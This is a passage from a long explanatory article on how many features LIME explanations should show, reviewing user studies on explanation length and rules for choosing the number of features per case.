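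On the customer churn data, the top six features passed in about 60% of cases and the top four in only about 30%. The longer list was more stable because the larger gap came after the sixth feature more often than after the fourth. The pass rate also rose and fell as K increased on the heart disease data, and it was low at every length on data about mobile phones. In general, though, the distributions overlapped more towards the bottom of the ranking, which helps explain why short lists do better on average.

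Even a list of two features can change between runs. In the weight-of-evidence paper, Conti and colleagues explained predictions of who survived the Titanic. LIME's top two features were sex and ticket class in every run for 27 of 50 passengers, but the other 23 got a different pair at least once. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 images and found strong agreement on the order of the top ten patches, averaging 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1. That study chose the ten patches by their average weight over all the runs, so the score does not measure how often one of them would have dropped out of a single run's top ten.

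The gap at the cut-off therefore matters more than K itself, and this gap varies from case to case. Running LIME ten times with the same K will usually reveal a near tie. If the same two features keep swapping last place, including both or leaving both out should give a more stable list. In the lime package, this comparison also calls for setting the selection method explicitly, because the default changes when K goes from six to seven.

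## What happened when people were shown two features instead of eight?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) varied the number of features in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. These experiments did not use LIME, and the original LIME experiments did not vary the number of features between groups.

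The researchers wanted to know how well people could predict the model's output (simulation), how closely they followed it when doing so was a good idea, and how well they noticed and corrected a badly wrong output (error detection). The researchers put their hypotheses on record before they collected the data (pre-registration).

### Two models with the same answers

The two-feature model used the number of bathrooms and the floor area:

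price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

An apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet therefore comes to $1,015,000, which participants saw rounded to $1.0 million. The eight-feature model kept these three numbers and added weights for bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. The extra features hardly changed its accuracy, since both models accounted for 82% of the variation in prices. The researchers picked ordinary apartments for which the two models' rounded predictions were the same.

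In a 2 × 2 design, four groups of participants each saw one of the two models, either with its weights visible or as a black box. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about every apartment, even if the model used only two. Since the two models made identical predictions, any difference between the four groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

Experiment 1 had 1,250 participants, all US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments had odd layouts, and the averages below cover only the other ten.

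| What participants saw | Error in guessing the model's output | Distance of own estimate from the model's | Error of own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible weights | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, visible weights | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, black box | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, black box | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
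| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

### Predicting the model's output

People who saw two weights were best at predicting the model's output. The difference between them and the other three groups was about twelve times its standard error (t(994) = −12.06). Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 750 new people and used prices a tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused participants. The result was nearly as strong (t(594) = −10.41).

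A LIME chart always shows its weights, so the most relevant comparison is between the two groups that could see the weights. Their error was $132,000 with two features and $261,000 with eight. With two features, showing the weights reduced the error by $74,000 compared with a black box, but with eight features the error was $22,000 higher. Perhaps people can add up two terms but give up when there are eight.

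Even the group with two visible weights did much worse than it could have. A participant who applied the formula correctly would have missed the rounded predictions by only about $27,000 on average. Everyone got $2.50 regardless of accuracy, so many people may not have bothered to do the arithmetic.

### Following the model

On the ten ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model. Its rounded predictions missed the sale prices by about $165,000 on average, while people who had a model missed by at least $232,000. The researchers expected people to stay closer to the visible two-feature model than to the eight-feature black box, but found no significant difference (p = 0.5 in Experiment 1 and 0.63 in Experiment 2).

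This null result is informative because the estimate was fairly precise. In Experiment 1, the visible two-feature group was $4,000 further from the model, with a standard error of roughly $6,000. The visible two-feature model probably brought people no more than about $10,000 closer, if it brought them closer at all.

People's reported confidence in the model was a poor guide to how they used it. In Experiment 1, people who saw the two-feature model's weights rated their confidence in its predictions 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than people with the eight-feature black box, but they did not follow the model any more closely. The difference in confidence was not significant in Experiment 2.

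### The apartment with three bathrooms

The twelfth apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented it to exploit the models' large weight on bathrooms, which accounted for $1.05 million of the predicted $1.5 million price. The apartment had no sale price, but they were confident that $1.5 million was far too high. They therefore treated participants' estimates that were further from the model's as better error detection.

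People who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's price than those with a black box (p = 0.003 in Experiment 1 and p < 0.001 in Experiment 2). The researchers had expected visible weights to help people catch the model's mistake. The difference was modest. Calculated from the paper's analysis-of-variance tables, it was about $37,000 in Experiment 1, or a fifth of a standard deviation, and about a third of a standard deviation in Experiment 2.

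Making the weights visible caused the harm, whichever model people saw. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues write that the number of features did not appear to have a strong effect on error detection, but their appendix is less clear-cut. For this apartment, the p-value for the number of features was 0.29 in Experiment 1, 0.045 in Experiment 2 and 0.001 in Experiment 3. The difference in Experiment 3 was about $44,000, slightly more than the effect of visible weights in Experiment 1. The test does not show which group corrected the price more, though anyone can check with the data in Poursabzi-Sangdeh's public repository. The published tests are not a good basis for claiming that two features make mistakes easier or harder to catch than eight.

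The eleventh apartment was real and less extreme, with one bedroom and two bathrooms in 750 square feet. It had sold for $649,000, but the models predicted $1.2 million and $1.1 million. People with a model estimated its price less accurately than people without one, and visible weights made their estimates even less accurate (p < 0.001 in Experiment 1 and 0.008 in Experiment 2). But visible weights did not significantly affect how far people's estimates were from the model's. The two measures can differ because people move away from the model's inflated price whether they raise it or lower it.

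### When people estimated the price first

In Experiment 3, 1,000 new participants estimated all twelve prices before they heard about any model. They then went through the apartments again, saw the model's prediction beside their own first estimate, and gave a final one. This let the researchers calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance they could have moved:

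|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

In the comparison the researchers had registered, the average was 0.64 for the visible two-feature model and 0.60 for the eight-feature black box, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.2). When the appendix compares all four groups, visible weights do have an effect (p = 0.001). Both groups who saw weights averaged 0.64, while the black-box groups averaged 0.55 with two features and 0.60 with eight. In Experiment 1, however, visible weights had moved people slightly further from the model on ordinary apartments (p = 0.016). Both effects are small and they point in opposite directions, so they don't show that visible weights generally make people follow a model either more or less closely.

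The effect on error detection disappeared in Experiment 3. For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the weights corrected the price about as much as people who saw a black-box model (p = 0.85).

### Too much on the screen, or the wrong number?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two reasons for the change. One is information overload, by which they mean a crowded display that draws attention away from other items, not a limit on working memory. Participants who saw the weights had more numbers to look at and may have overlooked the strange layout. In Experiment 3, people had already studied each apartment before the weights appeared, so they had a better chance of noticing the three bathrooms.

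The other reason is anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number already in view, which is unrelated to anchoring a surrogate. In Experiments 1 and 2, participants gave their final estimate while looking at their own guess of the model's output. People who saw two weights could work out that the model would predict a high price, so the number on their screen was high. People with a black box wrongly assumed that the model would account for the odd layout, so they guessed lower. In Experiment 3, the number on the screen was the person's own first estimate, which the model could not have influenced.

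Experiment 4 separated the two explanations. It had 800 new participants, used only the two-feature model, and dropped the step in which people guessed the model's output. Half of the participants saw a message in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take this into account. The researchers also added a second invented apartment, with three bathrooms in only 350 square feet. These are the average estimates:

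| What participants saw | 726 square feet (model: $1.5 million) | 350 square feet (model: $1.1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Visible weights, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Black box, no warning | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Visible weights, warning | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Black box, warning | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

For both apartments, people who saw the weights without the warning gave estimates about $110,000 higher than people with a black box and no warning. They had no guess of their own on the screen, so anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation.

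With the warning, the gap vanished for the larger apartment. For the smaller one, it fell to about $50,000 and was no longer significant (p = 0.10). Based on the reported test statistics, the drop from $110,000 to zero is unlikely to be chance, but the drop to $50,000 could be. The warning also told people what to do, so its success doesn't prove that they had failed to notice the bathrooms. Some may have noticed them but trusted the model over their own judgment.

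Overload also fits a pattern that the researchers found when they went back to the first two experiments. The group that saw all eight weights, and so had the most on its screen, did worst on every measure for the ordinary apartments. These people were the least accurate at predicting the model's output, and their own price estimates were the furthest from the model's and the least accurate. The researchers had not registered this comparison, and the differences vary a lot in size. In Experiment 1, the gap between the best and worst groups was $129,000 for predicting the model but only $16,000, or about 1% of the average price, for estimating prices. In Experiment 3, however, people who saw eight weights stayed closer to the model than either black-box group.

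In Experiments 1 and 2, the effect of visible weights on the three-bathroom apartment did not differ significantly between two and eight features (p = 0.07 and 0.13). This fits the overload account less well, because if people overlook the odd layout when the display is crowded, they should overlook it more with eight weights than with two. People may instead find a price more justified when they can see how it adds up, whether it has two terms or eight. The researchers did not record where participants looked or what they were thinking, and they say interviews or think-aloud studies would help explain the behaviour.

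### Later studies of visible workings

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals. About half saw charts of how each of six features affected a model's prediction, and the rest had a black box. Among participants who had to decide in advance whether to rely on the model, the charts did not significantly increase the share who chose it. These participants could earn up to £5 for accuracy, so the lack of an effect is not limited to people on flat pay.

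A laboratory experiment by Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the apartment results. Participants received identical advice from algorithms that differed in complexity and in how much of their workings people could see. Seeing how the algorithm worked made people use its advice less when it was simple and more when it was complex. If too much information overwhelmed people, we would expect the opposite. In the first two apartment experiments, people deviated most from the predictions of the complex model with visible weights.

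Research on language models has produced results similar to the error-detection finding. *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024) studied a system that turns questions into database queries. Participants who saw the most detail found the explanations complicated, and those who saw the least were more cautious about accepting the system's output. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with a model more often, whether or not it was right. It also argues that helping someone predict a model is different from helping them judge whether its answers are correct. The apartment experiments illustrate this difference, since the people who best predicted the model were among those who corrected its worst mistake less.

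More features don't always make a model easier to predict, even when the explanation is short. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tested explanations of language models' answers to questions about a text and found no improvement from highlighting three features instead of one.

### What carries over to LIME

In the apartment experiment, comparing two visible weights with eight is like comparing a short LIME chart with a long one. The clearest finding about length is that people predict a model better from two weights than from eight. Comparing visible weights with a black box is like asking whether to show a chart at all. The finding about missed mistakes comes from this second comparison, so it is a reason for caution about any LIME chart, and shortening the chart may not help.

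The researchers showed people the actual model rather than a surrogate like LIME's, so a participant who did the arithmetic correctly would get the right answer, apart from rounding. If a two-feature surrogate missed the complex model's output by $150,000 on average near some apartment, a reader who made no arithmetic mistakes would miss by $150,000 too. That is worse than the $132,000 error of real participants who were shown an exact model. Showing more features might reduce the surrogate's error but increase the reader's. The apartment study measures only the reader's error, because its two-feature model lost no fidelity to the eight-feature one.

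The apartment models were also global, with the same weights for every apartment, and people seem to have learned them. In a pilot for Experiment 3, participants estimated each apartment's price, saw the model and its prediction, and then revised their estimate. Those who saw the two-feature model's weights began to make first estimates that were closer to the model's predictions, before seeing those predictions (t(239) = −3.42). They had probably remembered how much a bathroom added to the price and used that amount again. LIME fits new weights for each case and may list different features, so a reader who carried a weight over from the previous chart could be misled. Some of the advantage of two visible weights may have come from learning them across apartments, in which case the advantage would be smaller for LIME.

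A feature missing from the two-feature model had no effect on its output, whereas a feature missing from a LIME explanation may still affect the output of the model being explained. The instructions also listed the two features the model used. Participants could see six facts that this model ignored, however, and some may have distrusted it for that reason. They were not told that adding those facts would barely improve its accuracy. The researchers also suspect that the eight-feature model's negative weight on total rooms looked like a mistake to some people. Either reaction would be caused by these particular models rather than by the number of features shown.

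The model's mistake was hard to spot in a list of weights. In the newsgroup example from the original LIME paper, "Posting" and "Host" stood out because they had nothing to do with religion. But bathrooms do affect the price of an apartment, so a reader had to notice that the weight was too large for this particular apartment. Showing the weights might help more when the model relies on an obviously irrelevant feature, but these experiments did not test that.

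All the participants were laypeople doing a short, unfamiliar task, and the error-detection results come from three unusual apartments, two of them made up. A property valuer or a data scientist might read eight weights easily, and might also be quicker to question a third bathroom. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say results could differ for experts, for classification, and in fields such as medicine or hiring. They suggest warning users about unusual cases and asking users for their own estimate before showing them the model's. Designers could add either measure to a LIME explanation without changing the number of features it shows.

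## What do other user studies say about the length of explanations?

The apartment experiments compared two lengths, and the two versions of the model were equally accurate. Other researchers have varied the length of rule lists, highlighted text and descriptions of a whole system. Longer explanations usually took more time to use, but whether they improved understanding depended on what was added.

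### What an extra line costs

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage and colleagues wrote rules about aliens so that participants couldn't rely on anything they already knew. An imaginary system recommended meals in one version and medicines in the other. A rule might be that an alien wants dairy or vegetables when it is grumpy and the weather is rainy.

Participants saw 2, 5 or 10 lines. They had to work out the system's recommendation (simulation), check whether a given recommendation fitted the rules (verification), or decide whether changing one fact would make a difference (counterfactual). The researchers recruited 900 people through Mechanical Turk, 150 for each of six experiments, and analysed responses from the 367 who met their criteria, mainly passing a set of practice questions. Two experiments, with 128 of these people, varied length. The others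 varied the number of newly defined concepts, such as a name for a combination of symptoms, and how often the same condition recurred.

| Change to the explanation | Extra seconds, medicines | Extra seconds, meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more item in each line's conclusion | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more defined concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more repetition of each condition | 1.9 | 0.9 |

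People therefore took about eight or nine seconds longer with ten lines than with two. After a correction for the large number of tests, extra lines had a significant effect in one of the two domains, and extra concepts had a significant effect in both.

The difference between one second and six comes partly from the design. Participants needed every defined concept to reach the answer, but they could scan the rules for a line that applied and skip the rest. A reader working out a linear surrogate's output can't skip any features, because every weight counts towards the total. An extra LIME feature could therefore take that reader more than a second. Someone who is only checking the list for absurd words can scan it, so about a second per extra feature seems more plausible for them.

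People also took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled it out each time. Grouping several features into one row, such as "finances", and defining that row in a note might therefore shorten a chart without saving the reader time.

The number of lines had no significant effect on accuracy. The estimates are fairly precise. For someone who gets 90% of questions right with two lines, the 95% confidence intervals for ten lines extend down to about 86% for meals and 88% for medicines. But the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably took longer over harder explanations rather than making more mistakes. Many of the people most likely to make mistakes had also been removed through the practice questions.

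An earlier version of the study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), gave a less reassuring result. It used only verification questions, with rules of 2, 6 or 10 lines. Each extra line added 3.3 to 3.8 seconds, about three times as much as in the later study, and accuracy fell as the rules got longer. The paper describes the effect on accuracy as small. However, its standard errors are so small that the reported weights must be changes in probability, so each extra line lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points. Going from two lines to ten would lower it by 9 to 14 points. The two studies used very similar materials, and it is not clear why they disagree.

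### When people understood more from fuller explanations

A short explanation can leave people with the wrong idea of how a system works. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, tested this with a music recommender. It chose artists by finding listeners with similar tastes, then chose songs with an ensemble of 100 decision trees. The researchers varied soundness (how true each part of an explanation is) separately from completeness (how much of the system the explanation describes). Seventeen people with no background in computer science each received one of four versions of the explanations and said why they thought the system had recommended each song.

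The group with the most accurate and complete explanations had three of the four highest scores for understanding. Most people who received a medium version scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected it to strike the best balance. People with accurate but incomplete explanations were also among the lowest scorers. Those with complete but oversimplified explanations had the second-highest average score but gave the three lowest trust ratings. The two groups with the more complete explanations found them more worth the effort than the other two groups found theirs.

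With only four or five people per group, any of these differences could be due to chance. The researchers also made explanations more complete mostly by adding other kinds of information, such as a flow chart of the whole process and the system's confidence in each song, rather than by listing more features. The number of song features changed with soundness. The most sound version showed several of the system's trees, which used up to seven features, while the least sound version showed a one-feature tree trained to imitate the system.

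That tree was a surrogate limited to one feature, but the researchers fitted it to all the training songs, whereas LIME would have fitted it around a single song. One participant who saw it couldn't understand why the system kept using loudness. The study is therefore better evidence for telling people how a system works than for raising K, though it suggests that a one-feature surrogate can reduce trust.

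Every participant also assumed at some point that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though they all had a complete list of its inputs. This is the opposite of the mistake people sometimes make when they assume that a feature missing from an explanation is unused.

Lage and colleagues cite two other studies in which detail made a difference. In 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson found that larger models can sometimes be easier to understand. In 2015, Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan found that very detailed explanations from systems that advise clinicians increased trust but also led people to rely on the systems too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented over-reliance but reduced trust. If longer explanations raise both trust and over-reliance, higher trust doesn't show that people are making better decisions. In the apartment experiments,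 by contrast, the number of visible weights had no consistent effect on whether people corrected a bad prediction.

With text, researchers can measure more directly when an explanation is too short. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) built a model that selects part of a film review and classifies the review from that part alone. They set the length of the selected part to between 10% and 50% of the review. Participants saw only the selected words and guessed whether the full review was positive or negative.

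When participants saw the 10% of the text that the model selected, they were right 61% of the time, compared with 63% for a random selection of the same length. At longer lengths, the model's selection was more useful than random words, and the improvement began to level off at about 40% of the text. Earlier studies on the same reviews had mostly used 10% to 30%.

For a 300-word review, 10% is 30 words, more than a typical LIME chart shows. A ten-word chart may still be useful, because people who read a LIME explanation normally have the whole text in front of them, while Shen and colleagues' participants had to judge a review from fragments. The researchers also used only reviews that the model had classified correctly, so participants could succeed by judging the review without learning anything about the model.

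### LIME at a fixed length

The creators of LIME ran three experiments with people in 2016. Each used explanations of a single length, so the results can't show which value of K is better. In the first, Mechanical Turk workers chose between the original newsgroup classifier and a cleaned one, trained on posts with many of the misleading words removed. The original classifier was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on a new collection of religious and atheist websites (57.3% against 69.0%).

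Each condition had 100 workers. Each worker saw explanations for six documents, with six words per explanation, and most picked the classifier that did better on the websites. LIME helped more than a method that deletes influential words until the prediction changes. Workers also did better when an algorithm chose documents whose explanations together covered many important words than when the documents were random. The explanations therefore helped people choose the better classifier, even though the other one had higher test accuracy.

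In the second experiment, workers improved the worse classifier by marking words to delete. Each worker saw ten documents with ten words per explanation, and the researchers retrained the classifier after each round. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. Over three rounds, workers removed about 200 words when the algorithm chose the documents and 157 when the documents were chosen at random. The classifier became much more accurate on the websites.

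A longer list could well help with this task, since a worker can delete only the words that appear. Ten explanations can show up to 100 different words if each lists ten, but only 60 if each lists six. With shorter lists, though, a worker could look at more documents in the same time.

For the third experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a classifier to tell photographs of wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 of them mentioned snow as a possible cause and 10 trusted the model. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted the model. No comparison group answered twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from thinking about the pictures again. Since the model relied on one obvious thing, a very short explanation would probably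 have been enough.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran a stricter test of whether LIME helps people predict a model's outputs. They fixed the length of explanations at five features and showed the weights, the baseline and the predicted output. The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken computer science or statistics. They first predicted a model's outputs after seeing examples without explanations, then predicted the same outputs again after seeing explanations. In one test, the explained examples were different from the cases participants had to predict. In the other, participants saw an explanation of a case and predicted the model's output after that case was edited. Half of the model outputs were wrong, so participants couldn't do well by guessing the true answer.

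LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points, from a baseline of about 71%, for a model that predicted income from the Adult census data (p = 0.014). For a model that classified single-sentence film reviews, it raised accuracy by only 1 point (p = 0.83). Both estimates have a margin of error of about 9 points. Hase and Bansal tested five methods on two kinds of data, and the census result would not be significant after a strict correction for ten comparisons. That result is encouraging, but a larger study would need to confirm it.

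One of their failures shows why a longer list isn't always the remedy. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Changing "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid" made the rating negative. LIME's list included all three of the original words, but every weight was below 0.04 and the baseline was 0.91, so nobody would have expected the edit to matter. LIME makes its samples by deleting words, never by adding new ones, so the surrogate had no information about what "devoid" would do, and listing a sixth or seventh word from the original sentence would not have supplied it.

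Hase and Bansal also tested a much longer explanation, which combined LIME with three other methods. Participants rated it among the best, but it improved their accuracy by just 0.3 points on the census data and 3.8 points on the reviews. Neither improvement was statistically significant. On the census data, the combined explanation looks worse than LIME alone, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

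In general, participants' ratings were a poor guide to how useful an explanation was. A rating one point higher on the seven-point scale was associated with a change of between −3 and +5 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction, so there may be no relationship. Asking people how many features they would like to see may therefore not reveal how many would help them.

In the test with separate examples, participants could not look back at the explanations while they made predictions, and some said it was hard to remember what they had learned. Working memory limits matter more here than for a chart that stays on the screen. Repeating this experiment with two, five and ten features could show whether shorter lists are easier to apply to new cases.

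### Ten words or twenty

Nguyen (2018) varied the length of LIME explanations in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*. Workers on CrowdFlower, another website for small paid tasks, read a film review or newsgroup post with either 10 or 20 words highlighted, and guessed how a neural network had classified it. The network had misclassified many of the documents.

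Besides LIME, Nguyen tested random words and two other ways of finding important ones. Word omission deletes each word in turn and measures the change in the output. Saliency uses calculus to estimate how sensitive the output is to each word. The percentages below are averages over all the documents, calculated from Nguyen's published results:

| Source of the highlighted words | Reviews, 10 words | Reviews, 20 words | Posts, 10 words | Posts, 20 words |
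|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53% | 51% | 61% | 62% |
| LIME, 500 samples | 79% | 80% | 76% | 72% |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 86% | 84% | 75% | 77% |
| Word omission | 88% | 85% | 73% | 76% |
| Saliency | 86% | 85% | 77% | 81% |

Doubling the number of highlighted words made almost no difference to the workers' accuracy. Averaged over the four methods that choose words deliberately, accuracy went from 85% to 84% on reviews and from 75% to 76% on posts. Nguyen does not test the effect of length, but each percentage in the table comes from 720 or 810 judgements, so differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance. The workers were clearly using the highlights, because their guesses were much worse when the highlighted words were random.

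The pattern was similar for documents that the network had misclassified, where workers couldn't succeed by judging the text for themselves. With LIME explanations built from 5,000 samples, they guessed the network's output for these reviews correctly 80% of the time when shown 10 words and 79% when shown 20. For the misclassified posts, they were correct 67% of the time with 10 words and 70% with 20.

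Changing which words workers saw had a larger effect. Nguyen took ten-word saliency explanations of film reviews and replaced some of the highlighted words with random ones. Accuracy fell from 86% to 80% with two replacements, 76% with four, 74% with six and 65% with eight. Replacing two of the ten words therefore lowered accuracy by more than adding ten words had raised it. LIME's instability is probably less harmful, because a near tie leads it to swap words of similar weight, while Nguyen's replacements were mostly irrelevant.

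Some explanations failed even though they contained the words behind the prediction. The network assigned one email from the atheism newsgroup to Christianity because of words such as "thank", "mail" and "question". These words were more common in the Christianity group, but a reader would not know that, and workers guessed atheism. Nguyen suggests also showing words that counted against the prediction, such as "atheists". If the explanation is limited to ten words, this would mean dropping some of the supporting words.

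Nguyen's results cover too narrow a range to show whether two or five words would have worked as well as ten. Workers also saw highlights without weights, so they had nothing to add up, and a longer list took less effort to use than a longer LIME chart would. Because they had the full text, they could have noticed some of the extra words without the highlighting.

### Studies in which length and accuracy change together

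None of these experiments both showed people LIME charts of several lengths and measured each chart's local fidelity. Nguyen varied the number of words but did not report how closely a surrogate limited to 10 or 20 words matched the network. In Shen and colleagues' study, the model changed with the length of the selection. A test of LIME's trade-off between sparsity and fidelity would have to let both the reader's error and the surrogate's error vary with the chart's length.

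*COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) studied a similar compromise in explanations of whole models. It starts with a generalized additive model, which fits a separate curve for each feature and adds up the values. Such a model can be accurate, but many wiggly curves are harder to read than a sparse linear model, which is less accurate. COGAM combines the two, using curves for some features and single marks on a chart for others.

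Their measure of difficulty counts "visual chunks" instead of features. A curve counts as one chunk, plus one for every point where it changes direction. The total is

cognitive load ∝ (chunks in curves) + α · (straight lines) + β · (bars),

where the researchers estimated α and β from how long people took to read and memorise charts. A feature left out of the chart adds nothing.

In the earlier example, the model's output rises with age, peaks in the third quartile and then falls, but LIME gave age a weight of zero for someone in the second quartile. A curve with one peak would show the effect and take up two chunks. If a bar takes up about one chunk, a designer could make room for the curve by removing two bars. A limit on the number of features doesn't allow for this, because it counts a complicated curve the same as a single bar.

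COGAM simplifies a chart by straightening its curves step by step. It shows a fully straightened curve as a bar and drops any feature whose effect has shrunk to zero. In NUS Computing's *Human-centred explainable AI*, an account from the researchers' university, team member Brian Lim says that measuring load numerically lets them choose which chunks to smooth away while limiting the loss of accuracy.

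Abdul and colleagues tested COGAM in simulations on four datasets and then with 398 people. They report that it can reduce cognitive load without reducing accuracy, or increase accuracy without increasing cognitive load. This is evidence that the form of an explanation matters as well as its length. But a COGAM chart applies to every case, so a person has to learn it only once, while LIME produces a new chart for each prediction. COGAM's accuracy is also measured over the whole dataset rather than the neighbourhood of one input. The benefit might be smaller for LIME, because readers have less time to get used to each chart.

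The way an explanation is presented may matter as well as its length. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) compares summaries with detailed explanations of the data behind a model, shown either all at once or in steps. People who received the details in steps took in more content than those who received summaries, but reported about the same mental effort. Showing all the details at once did not consistently improve people's critiques compared with a summary. Participants found summaries more comfortable, but the paper concludes that ease of use does not make an explanation adequate.

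The study did not use lists of features, so the result may not carry over to LIME. If it does, a chart could show three features and let the reader ask for more. The software should then fit one surrogate with, say, ten features and reveal its rows gradually, because requesting a new explanation at each step could change the rows already on the screen.

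## Can a rule choose the number of features for each case?

Ribeiro and colleagues suggested that the limit on the number of features, K, could differ for each input. With a constant K of ten, LIME can list ten words whether two words drove the prediction or two hundred did. Software can instead compute K for each input, using either a target for accuracy or a penalty on the weights.

### Fixing the length, the error or the price

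LIME fixes the number of features, K, and minimises the error. Koriche and colleagues also describe the reverse problem, in which the user sets a tolerable error and the software searches for the smallest set of features that meets it. A penalty method instead minimises the error plus α times the sum of the absolute weights, and shows however many features have non-zero weights. K-LASSO uses the same penalty but adjusts α until K features remain.

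With a fixed K, every chart takes about the same effort to read, but some track the model closely and others don't. With a fixed error, every chart is about equally accurate, but one may have three rows and the next eighteen. With a fixed penalty per feature, both length and accuracy vary from case to case. Only the reduction in error needed to justify another feature stays the same, and readers can't see that on the chart.

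The two models from the earlier table on the effect of a cap show how differently these rules behave. One has weights of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, and the other has twenty equal weights, here 0.05 each. Suppose each feature is a word, and each altered copy keeps each word with probability one half, independently of the other words.

A rule that adds features until they capture at least 90% of the linear signal stops at three for the unequal model, and those three capture 94%. In the equal model, each word supplies 5% of the signal, so the rule sets K to 18.

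Under the penalty rule, the Lasso keeps a word only if the word's covariance with the output exceeds the penalty α. A word that appears in half of the copies has a variance of 0.25, so its covariance with the output is a quarter of its weight. A penalty of 0.01 therefore keeps words with weights above 0.04, and a penalty of 0.02 keeps words with weights above 0.08. The percentages below assume a refit after selection.

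| Rule | Six unequal weights | Twenty equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Show five features | 5 features, 99% of the signal | 5 features, 25% |
| Reach 90% of the signal | 3 features, 94% | 18 features, 90% |
| Price of 0.01 | 6 features, 100% | 20 features, 100% |
| Price of 0.02 | 4 features, 98% | no features, 0% |

For the model with equal weights, the penalty rule shows all the words when the penalty is below 0.0125 and none when it is above. Near that threshold, sampling noise would arbitrarily include some words and exclude others.

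### When no short explanation is faithful

A list of eighteen words defeats the purpose of a cap. A tool with a 90% target and a limit of ten features has to exceed the limit or report that no explanation of ten features meets the target. The second option is still useful to the reader, because the tool could show ten words and state that they account for half of what a linear explanation can capture. For the unequal model, the same tool would stop at three words without a warning.

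Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a faithful linear explanation may not exist. They suggest that software could use its estimate of faithfulness to choose between families of explanation. That would help when the problem is nonlinearity, but not with the twenty equal weights, because that model is already linear and just uses many words.

The designer also has to decide what the 90% is a percentage of. Peltola (2018), in *Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations of Bayesian Predictive Models via Kullback–Leibler Projections*, measured a surrogate's "relative explanatory power", which is one minus the ratio of the information the surrogate loses to the information a surrogate with no features loses. (For normally distributed outputs with constant variance, this is the same as R².) Peltola explained why a neural network had misread a handwritten 8 as a 3. As the explanation included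 more pixels, its relative explanatory power levelled off at about 0.85.

A rule requiring an R² of 0.90 would have failed on that image even with every pixel in the explanation. A rule requiring 90% of the full linear surrogate's R² would have stopped at about 0.77. The second rule can always be met, but it doesn't show the error due to nonlinearity, so a tool that uses it should also report the overall R².

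Another possible target is 90% of the total absolute weight. The unequal model then needs four words instead of three.

### Finding the smallest list

If the features are independent and vary equally, the software can add them in order of absolute weight until it reaches the target. If they are correlated, a shortcut such as forward selection may return more features than necessary. In the earlier lending example, it would return three features for a 90% target, although income and savings are enough.

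The rule could also set a target for relevance error, which is the share of neighbours matching the listed conditions that get a different output from the case being explained. The list would then grow until that share is low enough. In Koriche and colleagues' loan example, tolerating an error of 2% shortens the list from six conditions to two.

Anchors, which LIME's creators published in 2018, works this way. It builds a rule from a set of conditions and uses sampling to estimate how often the model gives the same answer when those conditions hold. It keeps adding conditions until that share passes a threshold the user sets. Koriche and colleagues point out that Anchors doesn't guarantee anything about the rule's length. Anchors can always reach the threshold by including every feature, so it has the same problem as the list of eighteen words.

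No efficient method is likely to find the shortest such list in every case. Koriche and colleagues review proofs that deciding whether K features can meet a relevance target is NP-hard for decision trees and NP^PP-hard for neural networks. NP^PP combines a search with a count. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are about 75 million sets of five to search and, for each set, about 4 × 10²⁸ combinations of the other 95 features' values to count over. Koriche and colleagues also prove that the problem remains NP^PP-hard for neural networks when the explanation is an anchored linear surrogate instead of a plain set of features.

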